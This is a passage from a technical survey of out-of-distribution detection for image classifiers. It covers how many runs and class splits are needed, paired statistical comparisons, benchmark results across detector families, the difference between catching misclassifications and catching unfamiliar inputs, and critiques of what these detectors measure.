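There are 210 ways to choose six known classes from the ten in CIFAR-10, and about 5 × 10²⁹⁰ ways to choose 600 from ImageNet's thousand. Papers that split one data set usually try three to five of these splits. Kirchheim and colleagues were early to show how little so few splits can establish. They ran the softmax detector on five class splits of handwritten digits with 100 seeds each, and its AUROC varied between splits and between seeds within each split.

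Their main experiment compared softmax, temperature scaling, ODIN, Monte Carlo dropout and OpenMax, which adds an "other" class to the classifier's output. They ran 1,000 simulations of each method on each data set of colour images, with a new class split and a newly trained network each time. They then held 10,000 of the five-run contests described earlier, which imitate a typical published experiment.

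Five runs are not enough, because no method won nearly every contest. ODIN usually had the best chance of winning, but temperature scaling and OpenMax also won a substantial share on every data set and every metric. In the Tiny ImageNet result mentioned earlier, each of the five methods won more than 15% of the contests, compared with the 20% each would win by luck alone.

Kirchheim and colleagues also counted how many runs a standard significance test needed to detect a difference in AUROC between two methods. Five or fewer runs were enough for only six pairings across all the data sets, and even 1,000 were too few for several others.

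These comparisons probably understate how well five runs can work. Each method's five runs came from a separate draw, so one method could get easy splits and another hard ones. Giving every method the same five splits removes that difference. However, the count of six pairings may be too generous, because repeating a test after each new run raises the chance of a false positive.

With a fixed number of networks, it is usually better to try more splits than more seeds per split. If S is the number of splits and R the number of seeds for each, the variance of the average result is

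σ²(split) / S + σ²(seed) / (S · R)

Suppose the standard deviation is 2 points between splits and 1 point between seeds, and there is enough compute to train ten networks. Two splits with five seeds each give a standard error of √(4/2 + 1/10), or 1.45 points. Ten splits with one seed each give √(4/10 + 1/10), or 0.71 points.

The same reasoning applies to other sources of variation. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021), in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks*, measured them separately on five tasks, none of them OOD detection. Resampling the data caused the most variance. New starting weights generally caused less than half as much, and repeating the search for settings caused about as much as new starting weights. Runs that share whatever the researcher keeps fixed are correlated. If that correlation is ρ, the average of k runs has variance

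σ² · (1/k + ρ · (k − 1)/k)

which never falls below ρσ². With ρ = 0.5, a hundred runs are worth barely two independent ones. Bouthillier and colleagues found roughly this in practice. When they changed only the starting weights, even a large number of runs was worth at most about two complete repetitions, so they recommend randomising as many sources as possible.

### Redrawing the reference data

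A feature-based detector would give different scores if someone had collected different training pictures, even with the same network. In the September 2026 experiment on reference sets described earlier, Lee and Kang redrew each class's pictures 200 times. Their rule gives the standard deviation T of a score, here the distance to the nearest class mean, as approximately

T ≈ σ / √n

where σ is the spread of the nearest class in the direction of the input and n is its number of reference pictures. Four times as many pictures therefore halve T.

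With a small extra term for the overall mean, this formula explained 82% to 97% of the variation in T on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet and a skin-lesion dataset. On the lesion dataset, where class sizes differ greatly, the share fell from 92% to 28% when Lee and Kang replaced each class's count with the average count.

Movement in a score matters only if it carries the score across the threshold t. The probability of that is about

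Φ(−|S − t| / T)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. The otter from the earlier example is at an ordinary distance of 3.61 from the cat mean, and cats have a spread of 1.39 in that direction. With a threshold of 3.4, the detector flags the otter. If it had learned from 25 cats, T would be 0.28, and a redrawn set of cats would reverse the verdict about 23% of the time. With 100 cats the figure is 7%, and with 400 it is well under 1%.

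This measures repeatability, and a detector can repeat the same mistake every time. Lee and Kang also held the network fixed, although new training data would change it too, and they measured changes in individual scores rather than in AUROC. But redrawing the reference set requires no training, so a comparison can easily include it, especially when some classes have few pictures.

### What three runs can show

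The average of k independent runs has a standard error of s/√k, where s is the standard deviation between runs. With few runs, s is a rough estimate, so a 95% interval has to use Student's t distribution, which allows for that. The table gives the interval's half-width as a multiple of s.

| Independent runs | Half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | 8.98 s |
| 3 | 2.48 s |
| 5 | 1.24 s |
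| 10 | 0.72 s |
| 20 | 0.47 s |

Going from three runs to five halves the interval. After that, the returns diminish.

For the three CIFAR-10 networks that Zhang and colleagues trained, the 95% intervals for near-OOD detection are 88.03 ± 0.62 for softmax and 84.20 ± 5.96, or about 78% to 90%, for Mahalanobis distance. The "±2.40" in their table for Mahalanobis distance is a standard deviation, and reading it as a 95% interval would understate the uncertainty by more than half.

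The two intervals overlap, but that does not settle whether softmax is better, because both detectors ran on the same three networks and the intervals don't account for this.

### Comparing run by run

A paired analysis subtracts one detector's result from the other's within each run, then studies the differences. If X and Y are the two results,

Var(X − Y) = Var(X) + Var(Y) − 2 Cov(X, Y)

With equal variances, this becomes the earlier formula for two detectors that share a network, and a positive covariance again reduces the variation in the differences. *When Does Pairing Seeds Reduce Variance?* (2025) likewise found, in a simulated economy, that shared seeds reduced the variance only when the paired outcomes were positively correlated.

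Scores from one trained network are already paired, while methods that require retraining are harder to pair. An ordinary network and an outlier-exposure network can start from the same seed, but the outliers change the first update. Jordan's experiments confirmed that training is extremely sensitive to its starting conditions, so the two networks may soon have little in common beyond their data. Sharing seeds still takes no extra compute, and sharing class splits should help much more, since some splits are harder for every method.

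Pairing is compatible with the advice to randomise everything. Both methods should use the same split, seed and data order within a run, and all of these should change between runs.

#### A worked example with five networks

Fang and colleagues published results for each of their five DenseNets, so anyone can pair them. The table gives AUROC with the plant photographs as OOD data.

| Network | Softmax | Energy | Difference |
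|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 87.18 | 88.63 | 1.45 |
| 2 | 87.28 | 89.67 | 2.39 |
| 3 | 87.10 | 89.61 | 2.51 |
| 4 | 87.20 | 89.77 | 2.57 |
| 5 | 86.19 | 87.56 | 1.37 |
| Average | 86.99 | 89.05 | 2.06 |

The differences have a standard deviation of 0.60, so the standard error of their mean is 0.60/√5 = 0.27. With five runs the t multiplier is 2.78, which gives a 95% interval of 2.06 ± 0.74, or 1.32 to 2.80 points.

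If each detector had been run on its own five networks, with the same averages and spreads, the interval would have been about 2.06 ± 1.17. The two detectors' results have a correlation of 0.88, mostly because both did poorly on network 5. Without pairing, each detector would need about 16 networks to match the precision of these five.

The bootstrap is an alternative that does not assume a normal distribution. It draws five differences at random, with replacement, from the five observed, averages them, and repeats this thousands of times. The middle 95% of those averages runs from 1.61 to 2.51. This interval looks too narrow, because no resample can contain a difference smaller than 1.37 or larger than 2.57. The bootstrap is more useful with many test images than with five runs.

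#### A test that needs six runs

*When +1% Is Not Enough* (Du, 2025) proposes a strict rule for small gains. An improvement counts only if a corrected bootstrap interval lies above zero and a sign-flip test gives a p-value below 0.05. If two methods are equally good, each difference between them is as likely to be negative as positive. In its exact form, the sign-flip test therefore tries every combination of plus and minus signs and counts how many give an average at least as far from zero as the observed one.

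With three paired differences, a sign-flip test has only eight combinations of signs to compare. Even if all three differences favour the new method, two of the eight combinations (all plus and all minus) are at least as extreme, so the p-value cannot fall below 0.25. Du used three seeds throughout, and the rule never accepted a gain. For one text classifier, an ordinary unpaired test gave a p-value of 0.003 for a one-point gain in accuracy. The sign-flip test gave 0.24, slightly under 0.25 because Du sampled signs at random instead of trying all eight combinations. The 0.24 is a result of having only three runs and is not evidence that the gain was false.

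Du expects the rule to be less conservative with five or more runs. But five differences with the same sign give a p-value of 2/32, or 0.0625, so energy's win on all five DenseNets would still fail. At least six runs are needed to pass, with a minimum p-value of 2/64. The t interval gives a firmer conclusion from the same five differences because it makes the stronger assumption that they are normally distributed. When the two methods disagree, training a sixth network is better than choosing the more convenient test.

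#### How large a difference matters

Bouthillier and colleagues prefer to compare methods by how often one beats the other. They suggest calling A better than B if A wins at least 75% of paired runs and the confidence interval for its win rate excludes 50%. In their simulations, judging by a single run missed about 75% of real improvements, with a false positive rate of about 10%. Their criterion, applied to 50 runs, missed about 30%, with a false positive rate of about 5%.

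Counting wins can mislead when the scores come from the same network. One score could beat another by only 0.05 points on every network, a difference too small to matter. Researchers therefore need to choose the smallest difference they care about before seeing the results. If they choose one point, energy passes on the plant photographs because the whole interval for its advantage is above one point.

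The smallest interesting difference also determines the number of runs. If it is δ, and the paired differences have standard deviation s_d, an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level requires roughly

k ≈ 8 · (s_d / δ)² + 2

With s_d = 0.6, as in the example, detecting a true gain of 0.6 points takes about 10 networks, and detecting a gain of 0.3 points takes about 34. Five networks are unlikely to be enough to rank detectors that are half a point apart.

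### Several test sets

Four OOD test sets and five networks give 20 differences, but these are not independent. All four test sets are evaluated with the same networks and the same ID images, and two of them consist of scenes. A t interval that treats all 20 differences as independent would be too narrow.

Averaging over the test sets within each network is safer and leaves one difference per network. For energy against softmax, the five averages give a gain of 4.47 points, with a 95% interval of 4.05 to 4.88. This interval applies to new seeds on the same four test sets. The paper should also report the separate gains, which range from 2.06 to 6.16, to show how much the choice of test set matters.

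For claims across many ID data sets, researchers often use the Wilcoxon signed-rank test. It ranks the differences by size, adds up the ranks of the positive ones, and calculates how often random signs would give a total at least as lopsided. It needs at least six data sets to reach a p-value below 0.05. OpenOOD v1.5 has only four, and they are related because both CIFAR sets come from one collection and ImageNet-200 is part of ImageNet. With so few, it is better to report each result and the number of data sets on which each detector won.

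### A budget for a whole comparison

The number of networks to train depends on how many each result needs. A softmax score needs one network, which every other post-hoc score can share. An ensemble of five needs five networks to produce one result. The spread among its members shows how much single networks vary, but not how much another ensemble of five would differ. Colombo and colleagues varied the checkpoint along with the seed, but checkpoints from one run do not count as separate runs because they share a starting point and most of their training.

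Fang and colleagues found that ensembles reduced the variation. RankFeat's AUROC on the plant photographs had a standard deviation of 3.34 points for single networks and 0.99 for ensembles of four. But they drew the three ensembles of each size at random from the same five networks, and any two different groups of four from five share three members. Independent ensembles of four would therefore probably vary more.

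Five independent ensembles of five networks each require training 25 networks. The table gives the training budget for one data set and one recipe, with five independent results per method.

| Method | Networks per result | Networks used | New networks to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, energy, Mahalanobis, nearest neighbours, ViM, ReAct | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Outlier exposure | 1 | 5 | 5 |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 1 | 5 | 5 |
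| Deep ensemble of five | 5 | 25 | 20 |
| Total | | | 35 |

The ensembles need only 20 new networks because each ensemble can include one of the five ordinary networks. The ordinary networks are also the matched control for outlier exposure. Monte Carlo dropout needs no new training if the ordinary recipe already uses dropout. These counts exclude networks trained during the search for settings.

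Using two training recipes doubles the total to 70 runs. Adding the second recipe is usually more useful than training five more seeds of the first, since Krumpl and colleagues found that the model–method interaction accounted for 21% of the variance in AUROC. A group that can't train 25 networks for ensembles could train 15, enough for three ensembles of five, but the confidence interval would be twice as wide, measured in standard deviations. On full ImageNet, many groups can only download published weights, so they often have only one independent result per recipe.

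Five runs give a more reliable average for some methods than for others. Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *A Tale of Two Variances*, repeated regression experiments 50 times at each of nine training-set sizes. Monte Carlo dropout usually became steadily more consistent between runs as the training set grew. Single networks and deep ensembles trained to predict their own error had sudden peaks in variation at intermediate sizes on several real data sets. At the worst peak, a single network's result was within 10% of the 50-run average only 5.9% of the time. Ensembles of classifiers may vary less, but researchers should check the spread after five runs and add more runs where it is large.

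#### The results table to print

A results table should state how many independent results each row is based on and give the paired difference from a baseline. The next table does this for the five DenseNets, using AUROC on the plant photographs.

| Detector | Networks per result | Independent results | AUROC, average ± standard deviation | Difference from softmax (95% interval) | Beat softmax on |
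|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 1 | 5 | 86.99 ± 0.45 | | |
| ODIN | 1 | 5 | 89.67 ± 0.80 | +2.68 (2.14 to 3.23) | 5 of 5 |
| Energy | 1 | 5 | 89.05 ± 0.95 | +2.06 (1.32 to 2.80) | 5 of 5 |
| RankFeat | 1 | 5 | 84.15 ± 3.34 | −2.84 (−7.33 to 1.64) | 1 of 5 |
| Mahalanobis | 1 | 5 | 62.39 ± 4.22 | −24.60 (−29.70 to −19.50) | 0 of 5 |
| Energy, ensemble of four | 4 | 1 | 91.64 | +4.65 (no interval) | |

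RankFeat's average is below that of softmax, but the interval for the difference includes zero, so these five networks are not enough to rank the two. The ensemble has the highest AUROC but the weakest evidence, because five networks can form only one independent ensemble of four. Its figure is the average of the three overlapping draws. A complete table would report AUROC separately for near-OOD and far-OOD data, and add ID accuracy and compute.

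The per-network results belong in an appendix or a downloadable file, because every interval in the table depends on paired differences that can't be reconstructed from means and standard deviations. For example, the summary table of Zhang and colleagues gives near-OOD AUROC on CIFAR-10 as 88.03 ± 0.25 for softmax and 87.58 ± 0.46 for energy, but readers can't tell from these figures whether softmax scored higher on all three networks.

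## What have comparisons on shared splits found?

No family of detectors performs best on every dataset. On near-OOD data for CIFAR-10, the nearest-neighbours detector beats maximum softmax probability by 2.6 points of AUROC, but on near-OOD data for ImageNet it scores 4.9 points lower. Both results come from OpenOOD v1.5, in which Zhang and colleagues ran about 40 methods on shared data and computed all the post-hoc scores on the same trained networks. The table gives AUROC in percent for nine of those scores. The CIFAR-10 figures are averages over three ResNet-18 networks, and the ImageNet figures come from one ResNet-50.

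| Family | Detector | CIFAR-10 near | CIFAR-10 far | ImageNet near | ImageNet far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier-based | Maximum softmax | 88.03 | 90.73 | 76.02 | 85.23 |
| Classifier-based | Maximum logit | 87.52 | 91.10 | 76.46 | 89.57 |
| Classifier-based | Energy | 87.58 | 91.21 | 75.89 | 89.47 |
| Feature-based | Nearest neighbours | 90.64 | 92.96 | 71.10 | 90.18 |
| Feature-based | Mahalanobis | 84.20 | 89.72 | 55.44 | 74.25 |
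| Feature-based | Relative Mahalanobis | 89.80 | 92.20 | 76.99 | 86.38 |
| Hybrid | ViM | 88.68 | 93.48 | 72.08 | 92.68 |
| Hybrid | ReAct | 87.11 | 90.42 | 77.38 | 93.67 |
| Hybrid | ASH | 75.27 | 78.49 | 78.17 | 95.74 |

The reversal between nearest neighbours and softmax is confined to near-OOD data. On far-OOD data, nearest neighbours won on all four benchmarks, by 2.2 to 5.0 points. The reversal also occurs without the larger network. On ImageNet-200, where Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 networks as they did for CIFAR-10, softmax led on near-OOD data by 83.34% to 81.57%. This may be because a data set with hundreds of classes has many look-alikes, so images from a new class often lie close to some training image, but no experiment in the benchmark tests this explanation.

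### One detector cannot stand for its family

Relative Mahalanobis distance differs from the plain version only in subtracting a background distance. On near-OOD data for ImageNet, that subtraction raises the score by 21.6 points, from 20.6 below softmax to 1.0 above it. A paper that used only one version to represent feature-based detection would therefore reach a different conclusion about softmax depending on which it chose.

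Averaging over the feature-based family doesn't solve the problem, because the average depends on which detectors are included. The benchmark has four that use only last-layer features (the three in the table and SHE, which scored 73.78%). Their average on near-OOD data for ImageNet is 69.3%, but it rises to 74.0% without plain Mahalanobis distance. The benchmark's seven classifier-based detectors that use only the network's outputs vary much less, with scores between 74.8% and 77.1%. On this test, a single detector can therefore fairly represent the classifier-based family, but not the feature-based one.

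On the same test, the best members of each family score within 1.2 points of each other. Softmax with temperature scaling reached 77.14%, relative Mahalanobis 76.99% and ASH 78.17%. But picking the best member requires test data, and the best member changes from one dataset to another. Nearest neighbours led its family on CIFAR-10 but reached only 71.10% on ImageNet. ASH is last of the nine on both CIFAR-10 tests and first on both ImageNet tests.

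The network can affect a detector's results as much as the data. Zhang and colleagues also ran several detectors on two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T. Both classify ImageNet more accurately than the ResNet-50 (81.1% and 81.6% against 76.2%), but they were no better at OOD detection overall. ASH and ReAct, the two best detectors on the ResNet-50, did much worse on the transformers, while relative Mahalanobis distance did much better. Zhang and colleagues suspect that researchers designed most post-hoc scores around convolutional networks such as ResNets.

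Changing how the network was pretrained sometimes helped more. Another test used only simple scores (maximum softmax and maximum logit) to compare an ordinary ImageNet classifier with DINOv2 and CLIP networks of the same size. DINOv2, which was pretrained without labels on a large image collection and had a linear classifier added on top, beat the ordinary classifier on every OOD test and in accuracy. CLIP, used without any training on ImageNet, was much better than the ordinary classifier on far-OOD data but showed no clear advantage on near-OOD data. These gains are hard to attribute to better features alone, because the pretraining collections are so large that they may include the OOD classes, a problem described earlier.

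LogitNorm, which trains the classifier on logits scaled to a fixed length, reached 92.33% on near-OOD data and 96.74% on far-OOD data for CIFAR-10, compared with 90.64% and 93.48% for the best post-hoc scores. On ImageNet, it reached 74.62% and 91.54%, well below ASH on an ordinary network. Zhang and colleagues conclude that training methods do best on small data sets and post-hoc scores on large ones.

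### Can the trained network tell us which family will win?

If the ranking of detectors depends on the network, a measurable property of the network might predict it. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tested this in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*. They used four ID data sets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-100 with broader classes, and Tiny ImageNet), two kinds of network (a convolutional VGG-13 and a vision transformer) and three ways of training. They grouped the OOD sets into near, middle and far using the CLIP distances described earlier.

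The study ranked the detectors on each test, checked which differences in rank were statistically significant, and reported a top group with no significant differences among its members rather than a single winner. On convolutional networks, scores based on the margin between classes did best on near-OOD data. Scores that use the geometry of the features became more competitive as the OOD data moved further from the training data. These included fDBD and NNGuide, which combines nearest neighbours with the classifier's output. On fine-tuned transformers, most of the leading scores measured the error in reconstructing a feature vector from a few main directions of variation, which is the idea behind ViM's extra logit.

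They attribute these changes to neural collapse, which often appears late in training. The features of each class shrink towards a single point, the class means spread out evenly, and the weights of the last layer line up with those means. Scores based on class means and decision boundaries did better in networks closer to this state, while scores based on gradients or on the main directions of variation did better in networks further from it. The correlation between the collapse measurements and the detector rankings was between 0.37 and 0.70, depending on the training method.

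They also used this correlation to make predictions. They fitted a simple model for each detector on the VGG-13 networks, using eight collapse measurements to predict whether the detector was in the top group. They then applied the models, unchanged, to ResNet-18 networks to produce a shortlist of recommended detectors for each network. The performance gap between the best detector on the shortlist and the best detector overall was 55% to 80% smaller than the gap from using the best single detector on every network.

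The comparison somewhat favors the shortlist, which can hold several detectors and is judged by the best of them, while the fixed alternative is a single choice. A user would still have to choose from the shortlist without knowing which detector is best. Even so, the prediction used no OOD data from the new network, which is an advantage over a table of average results.

### Catching errors and catching unfamiliar inputs

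A classifier's prediction can be wrong because the input comes from a class the classifier doesn't know, or because the classifier has confused one known class with another. Failure detection means flagging predictions that should not be trusted for either reason. OOD detection covers only unknown classes, and misclassification detection covers only confusion between known ones. Some papers use "failure detection" to mean only misclassification detection.

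Suppose two detectors score six pictures, again with higher scores for more OOD-like inputs. The scores are invented.

| Picture | What happened | Detector X | Detector Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | Classified correctly | 0.1 | 0.2 |
| Ship | Classified correctly | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Frog, badly lit | Classified as a bird | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Horse | Classified as a deer | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| Otter | OOD | 0.3 | 0.7 |
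| House number | OOD | 0.8 | 0.8 |

Detector Y separates the two OOD pictures from the four ID ones with an AUROC of 100%, against 75% for X. This is the task that OOD benchmarks measure. X does better at separating the two misclassified ID pictures from the two correctly classified ones, with 100% against 50% for Y. X also does better at separating all four untrustworthy predictions, those on OOD or misclassified pictures, from the two correct ones, with 100% against 75%. Each detector gives each picture the same score in all three tasks, and only the grouping of the pictures changes.

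Krumpl and colleagues measured how well three scores separated correctly classified ImageNet pictures from misclassified ones across 56 ResNet-50 networks. Maximum softmax averaged an AUROC of 84.75%, nearest neighbours 63.15% and GRAM 50.03%, which is about chance. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also found that simple scores based on the predicted probabilities were best at catching misclassified pictures, on both convolutional networks and transformers.

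The two tasks are linked, because an ordinary OOD test also contains misclassified ID pictures. If a is the share of ID test pictures that the network classifies correctly, then

AUROC = a · AUROC(correct) + (1 − a) · AUROC(wrong)

where the two terms on the right compare OOD pictures with the correctly classified and the misclassified ID pictures separately. In the results of Krumpl and colleagues given earlier, these were 90.72% and 67.70% for softmax and 89.13% and 83.96% for nearest neighbours. With an accuracy of 76%, softmax gets 85.2% overall and nearest neighbours 87.9%. With an accuracy of 95%, softmax gets 89.6% and nearest neighbours 88.9%. If these averages applied to every network, softmax would win whenever accuracy was above about 91%. They don't apply exactly (nearest neighbours wins on CIFAR-10, where accuracy is 95%), but the formula shows how a harder classification task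 can count against softmax even if the detector itself has not changed.

Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2024), in *A noisy elephant in the room*, found the same weakness when they trained 396 classifiers, most of them on partly incorrect labels, and ran 20 detectors on each. Most detectors confused misclassified ID pictures with OOD ones. The extent of this confusion depends on the training recipe, since Krumpl and colleagues found almost no difference between correctly classified and misclassified pictures on networks trained with MixUp or CutMix.

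In medical imaging, too, the best detector depends on what it is meant to catch. In their review of earlier work, Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier report that feature-based scores led on OpenMIBOOD, a medical OOD benchmark. When another medical benchmark counted every source of failure, no score beat maximum softmax on all of them. A hospital needs warnings about both scans from an unfamiliar machine and ordinary scans that the classifier has misread. If it chose a detector by its ranking on the first task alone, it could end up with one that misses many of the misread scans.

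Measures designed for failure detection, such as the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC), combine the two. AURC accepts inputs one at a time, from most to least trusted, and averages the error rates among the accepted inputs after each step, counting every OOD input as an error. A lower AURC is better. For detector X in the example, the error rates are 0, 0, 1/3, 2/4, 3/5 and 4/6, which average 0.35. Detector Y ranks the misclassified frog first, so its error rates are 1, 1/2, 1/3, 2/4, 3/5 and 4/6, which average 0.60.

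A single early mistake dominates that result. A newer measure, AUGRC, divides the number of accepted errors by all six inputs instead of by the number accepted so far. X then scores 0.28 and Y 0.33, so X is still better, but by much less. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier used both measures, while Zhang and colleagues used AUROC, so the two studies could rank detectors differently even on the same networks.

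### Ensembles and dropout: very little evidence

None of these large comparisons provides much evidence on uncertainty-based detectors in the sense used here. OpenOOD v1.5 reports no results for deep ensembles or Monte Carlo dropout. Its "MDSEns" row is Mahalanobis distance combined over several layers of one network, not an ensemble of networks. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier trained some networks with dropout but switched it off at test time, and the 21 detectors of Krumpl and colleagues all use a single prediction.

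The first version of OpenOOD included both ensembles and dropout. But Zhang and colleagues note that it reported only one training run per method, so a lead of a point or two in its results is weak evidence that one method is better.

Two studies described earlier provide limited evidence. Kirchheim and colleagues found no consistent winner among Monte Carlo dropout and four classifier-based detectors, but they tested no feature-based distance such as Mahalanobis. In the ImageNet results of Fang and colleagues, an ensemble of four networks beat plain Mahalanobis distance by 29 points on plant photographs. But the ensemble used the energy score, not disagreement between its networks, and plain Mahalanobis distance is often the worst feature-based detector on ImageNet.

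None of the comparisons above tests mutual information across several trained networks against both averaged softmax and a good feature-based score, such as relative Mahalanobis distance, on the same images. There is therefore almost no evidence from shared splits on whether ensembles do better or worse than feature-based detectors.

### Why does the Gram-matrix detector do badly in one benchmark and well in another?

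GRAM has some of the worst results in OpenOOD v1.5, yet it has the second-best average rank among the 21 detectors that Krumpl and colleagues compared. In OpenOOD v1.5, it reached 58.66% on near-OOD data and 71.73% on far-OOD data with CIFAR-10 as the ID data set, and 61.70% and 79.71% with ImageNet. Krumpl and colleagues also used ImageNet as the ID data set, and GRAM averaged about 90% over all their networks and OOD groups.

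The detector works by recording which activations occur together. A layer of a convolutional network produces many maps, each showing where one pattern occurs in the picture. Multiplying every map by every other map, and adding up the products over all positions, gives a table of numbers called a Gram matrix. Higher-order versions raise the activations to a power first, which gives more weight to the strong ones. For each class, the detector stores the smallest and largest value of every entry seen in training. A new picture then gets a penalty for every value v outside the range for its predicted class:

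penalty = (min − v) / |min| if v is below the range, or (v − max) / |max| if v is above it

If an entry ranged from 2 to 10 in training, a value of 6 adds no penalty and a value of 12 adds a penalty of 0.2. The detector rescales each layer, then adds up the penalties over all entries and layers.

Tuning is the least likely explanation of the gap. Krumpl and colleagues list no adjustable settings for GRAM, while they retuned competing detectors such as ReAct, ASH and nearest neighbours on every network, which, if anything, should have helped them.

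The test sets differ because Krumpl and colleagues added handwritten digits, Fashion-MNIST and artificial images to OpenOOD's near and far groups. They found GRAM unusually reliable on these additions and suggest that its use of early layers helps with such simple images. But the additions can't explain the whole gap. If GRAM matched its OpenOOD results on the near and far groups, 61.70% and 79.71%, and scored 100% on the two added groups, its average over the four would be 85.4%, still well below 90%. More favourable networks can't explain the rest either, since Krumpl and colleagues found GRAM slightly better on the original ResNet-50 recipe, which OpenOOD used, than on the others.

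That leaves the code as a possible cause. Krumpl and colleagues used the version of GRAM in Humblot-Renaux and colleagues' modified copy of OpenOOD rather than OpenOOD's own, because the modified version follows the original implementation and uses the intermediate layers. The original paper, *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Examples with In-distribution Examples and Gram Matrices* (2019), reports that lower layers separated ID from OOD data much better than higher ones for every network and data set it tested. It also reports that higher-order matrices were much more useful than low-order ones. A version that used fewer layers or orders could therefore lose most of the signal.

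The CIFAR-10 results partly differ. With correct training labels, Humblot-Renaux and colleagues report 94.45% for GRAM. Their seven OOD sets include handwritten digits, house numbers and textures, which are also in OpenOOD's far group, as well as satellite images, food and product photographs, but not CIFAR-100 or all of Tiny ImageNet. They summarise results by the median over the OOD sets, which doesn't reflect how bad the worst results are, while OpenOOD uses the average. They also trained two other kinds of network besides ResNet-18.

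These differences seem to matter for another detector too. Layered Mahalanobis distance, which also uses early layers, scored 92.57% in their study but 73.90% on far-OOD data in OpenOOD v1.5. If its code was the same in both, the choice of test sets, networks and summary can raise such a detector's score by almost 19 points, and GRAM's gain on CIFAR-10 may have little to do with its code.

Neither paper runs both versions of GRAM on the same network and images, so the cause remains unknown. That test would need only the public ResNet-50 weights and OpenOOD's five ImageNet test sets. Until it is run, OpenOOD's figure is weak evidence against GRAM. GRAM's high rank in the other study is better evidence that it tolerates different training recipes than that it detects near-OOD inputs well. GRAM also did well in the tests with wrong labels. With about 40% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong through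 human error, it reached 88.60%, compared with 86.74% for Mahalanobis distance and 86.30% for nearest neighbours.

### Do these detectors measure the right thing?

Li and colleagues argue that neither a network's features nor its outputs can determine whether an input is out-of-distribution (OOD). A feature-based score measures how far the input's features are from those of the training data, while a classifier-based score measures the network's uncertainty about which known class the input belongs to. Either can be a poor indicator of whether the input is OOD, because the network was trained only to tell its known classes apart. For example, training a network to distinguish cars from trucks doesn't require it to learn what makes a dog different from both.

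In one small constructed case, a ResNet-18 trained on three CIFAR-10 classes (aeroplanes, cats and trucks) classified them with 95% accuracy. Its features for dogs, which were not in the training set, almost entirely overlapped with those for cats, and Mahalanobis distance had an AUROC of 53.7%. In another, a network trained only on cars and trucks classified dogs as trucks as confidently as it did real trucks.

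#### The oracle classifier

To measure how much of the error comes from the features, Li and colleagues used the test described earlier, in which a linear classifier, the oracle, learns from the OOD data it has to detect. They ran it on two ResNets and two vision transformers, all trained on ImageNet. The oracle still made many mistakes on new images from ImageNet-OOD, a hard set of unknown classes. They call this error irreducible because a feature-based detector has less information than the oracle and could not be expected to do better.

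The second part of the error comes from irrelevant features. To measure it, Li and colleagues used the feature selection described earlier, keeping the 32, 64, 128 or 256 main directions that gave Mahalanobis distance the highest AUROC. For the two vision transformers, this closed nearly all of the gap between Mahalanobis distance and the oracle. So these networks had mostly learned the useful features, but irrelevant ones made Mahalanobis distance a worse detector.

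Relative Mahalanobis distance and ViM are designed to reduce the influence of irrelevant directions using only ID data. On the transformers, they gave little or no improvement over plain Mahalanobis distance. This is compatible with relative Mahalanobis distance's strong results on transformers in OpenOOD v1.5, because the plain version also does well on some transformers, as it did in the tests by Guille-Escuret and colleagues described earlier.

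The word "irreducible" is slightly too strong. The oracle is linear and uses only the last layer, whereas Mahalanobis distance is a quadratic function of the features and GRAM uses earlier layers. A more flexible oracle with access to every layer might do better. The experiment shows that a large part of the error would remain even with a better linear score on the last layer. This still seriously limits most of the detectors in the table.

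#### Uncertainty about the class

Classifier-based scores have trouble with ambiguous ID pictures and with OOD pictures that networks classify confidently. Some ID pictures from ImageNet show several objects, and human annotators gave them several labels. The networks were much less certain about these pictures. When Li and colleagues compared only these pictures with ImageNet-OOD, the AUROC was about 60%. The networks were also as confident about pictures of striped textures as about ordinary ImageNet pictures, so every score Li and colleagues tried was near chance at telling the two apart.

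The same thing happened with text. They tested BART, a language model trained to decide whether one sentence follows from another, on sentence pairs taken from image captions. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar pairs, all four scores accepted at least 95% of the unfamiliar ones, which is no better than guessing.

Across 14 image networks and three OOD sets, maximum softmax accepted an average of 66.5% of the OOD images at that threshold. Figures for individual networks need care because they can differ widely between papers. With plant photographs as OOD data, Li and colleagues report that the maximum logit accepted 70.0% on a ResNet-50, while Krumpl and colleagues measured less than half that on the original ResNet-50 recipe. Different training recipes or different selections of plant photographs could explain the gap.

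#### Ensembles and generative models

Li and colleagues argue that disagreement within an ensemble is also the wrong quantity. With unlimited ID data, they say, only one set of weights would remain plausible, so the disagreement would vanish and the score would imply that there were no OOD inputs. They illustrate this with the final-layer experiment described earlier, in which detection got worse as the training data grew.

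That experiment is a weak test of ensembles because it trained one linear layer on fixed features, where more data must narrow the range of plausible weights. The members of a deep ensemble each learn their own features, and many different networks can make the same predictions on all ID inputs but different ones elsewhere. Even unlimited ID data would not force their predictions on otters to match. Whether deep ensembles keep that useful disagreement as the training set grows has to be tested on deep ensembles, not on a last-layer approximation.

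Generative models try to estimate p(x), the probability density of the training data, but p(x) alone is not enough to determine the probability that x is OOD. By Bayes' rule, that probability rises with the ratio p(x | OOD) / p(x), so it also depends on p(x | OOD).

Improving the model of the training data can make detection worse. Li and colleagues give an example with one number per input, where ID inputs follow a bell curve centred on 0 and OOD inputs follow one centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the ID data gives the lowest density to numbers far from 0 in either direction, and by direct calculation its AUROC is 85.5%. A bad model centred far below 0 gives lower density to larger numbers, and its AUROC is 92.1%, the best possible here. They found the same pattern in real features when they gradually replaced the covariance of the Gaussian model behind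 Mahalanobis distance with a trivial one. The fit to the ID data got worse, and detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

#### How strong is the critique?

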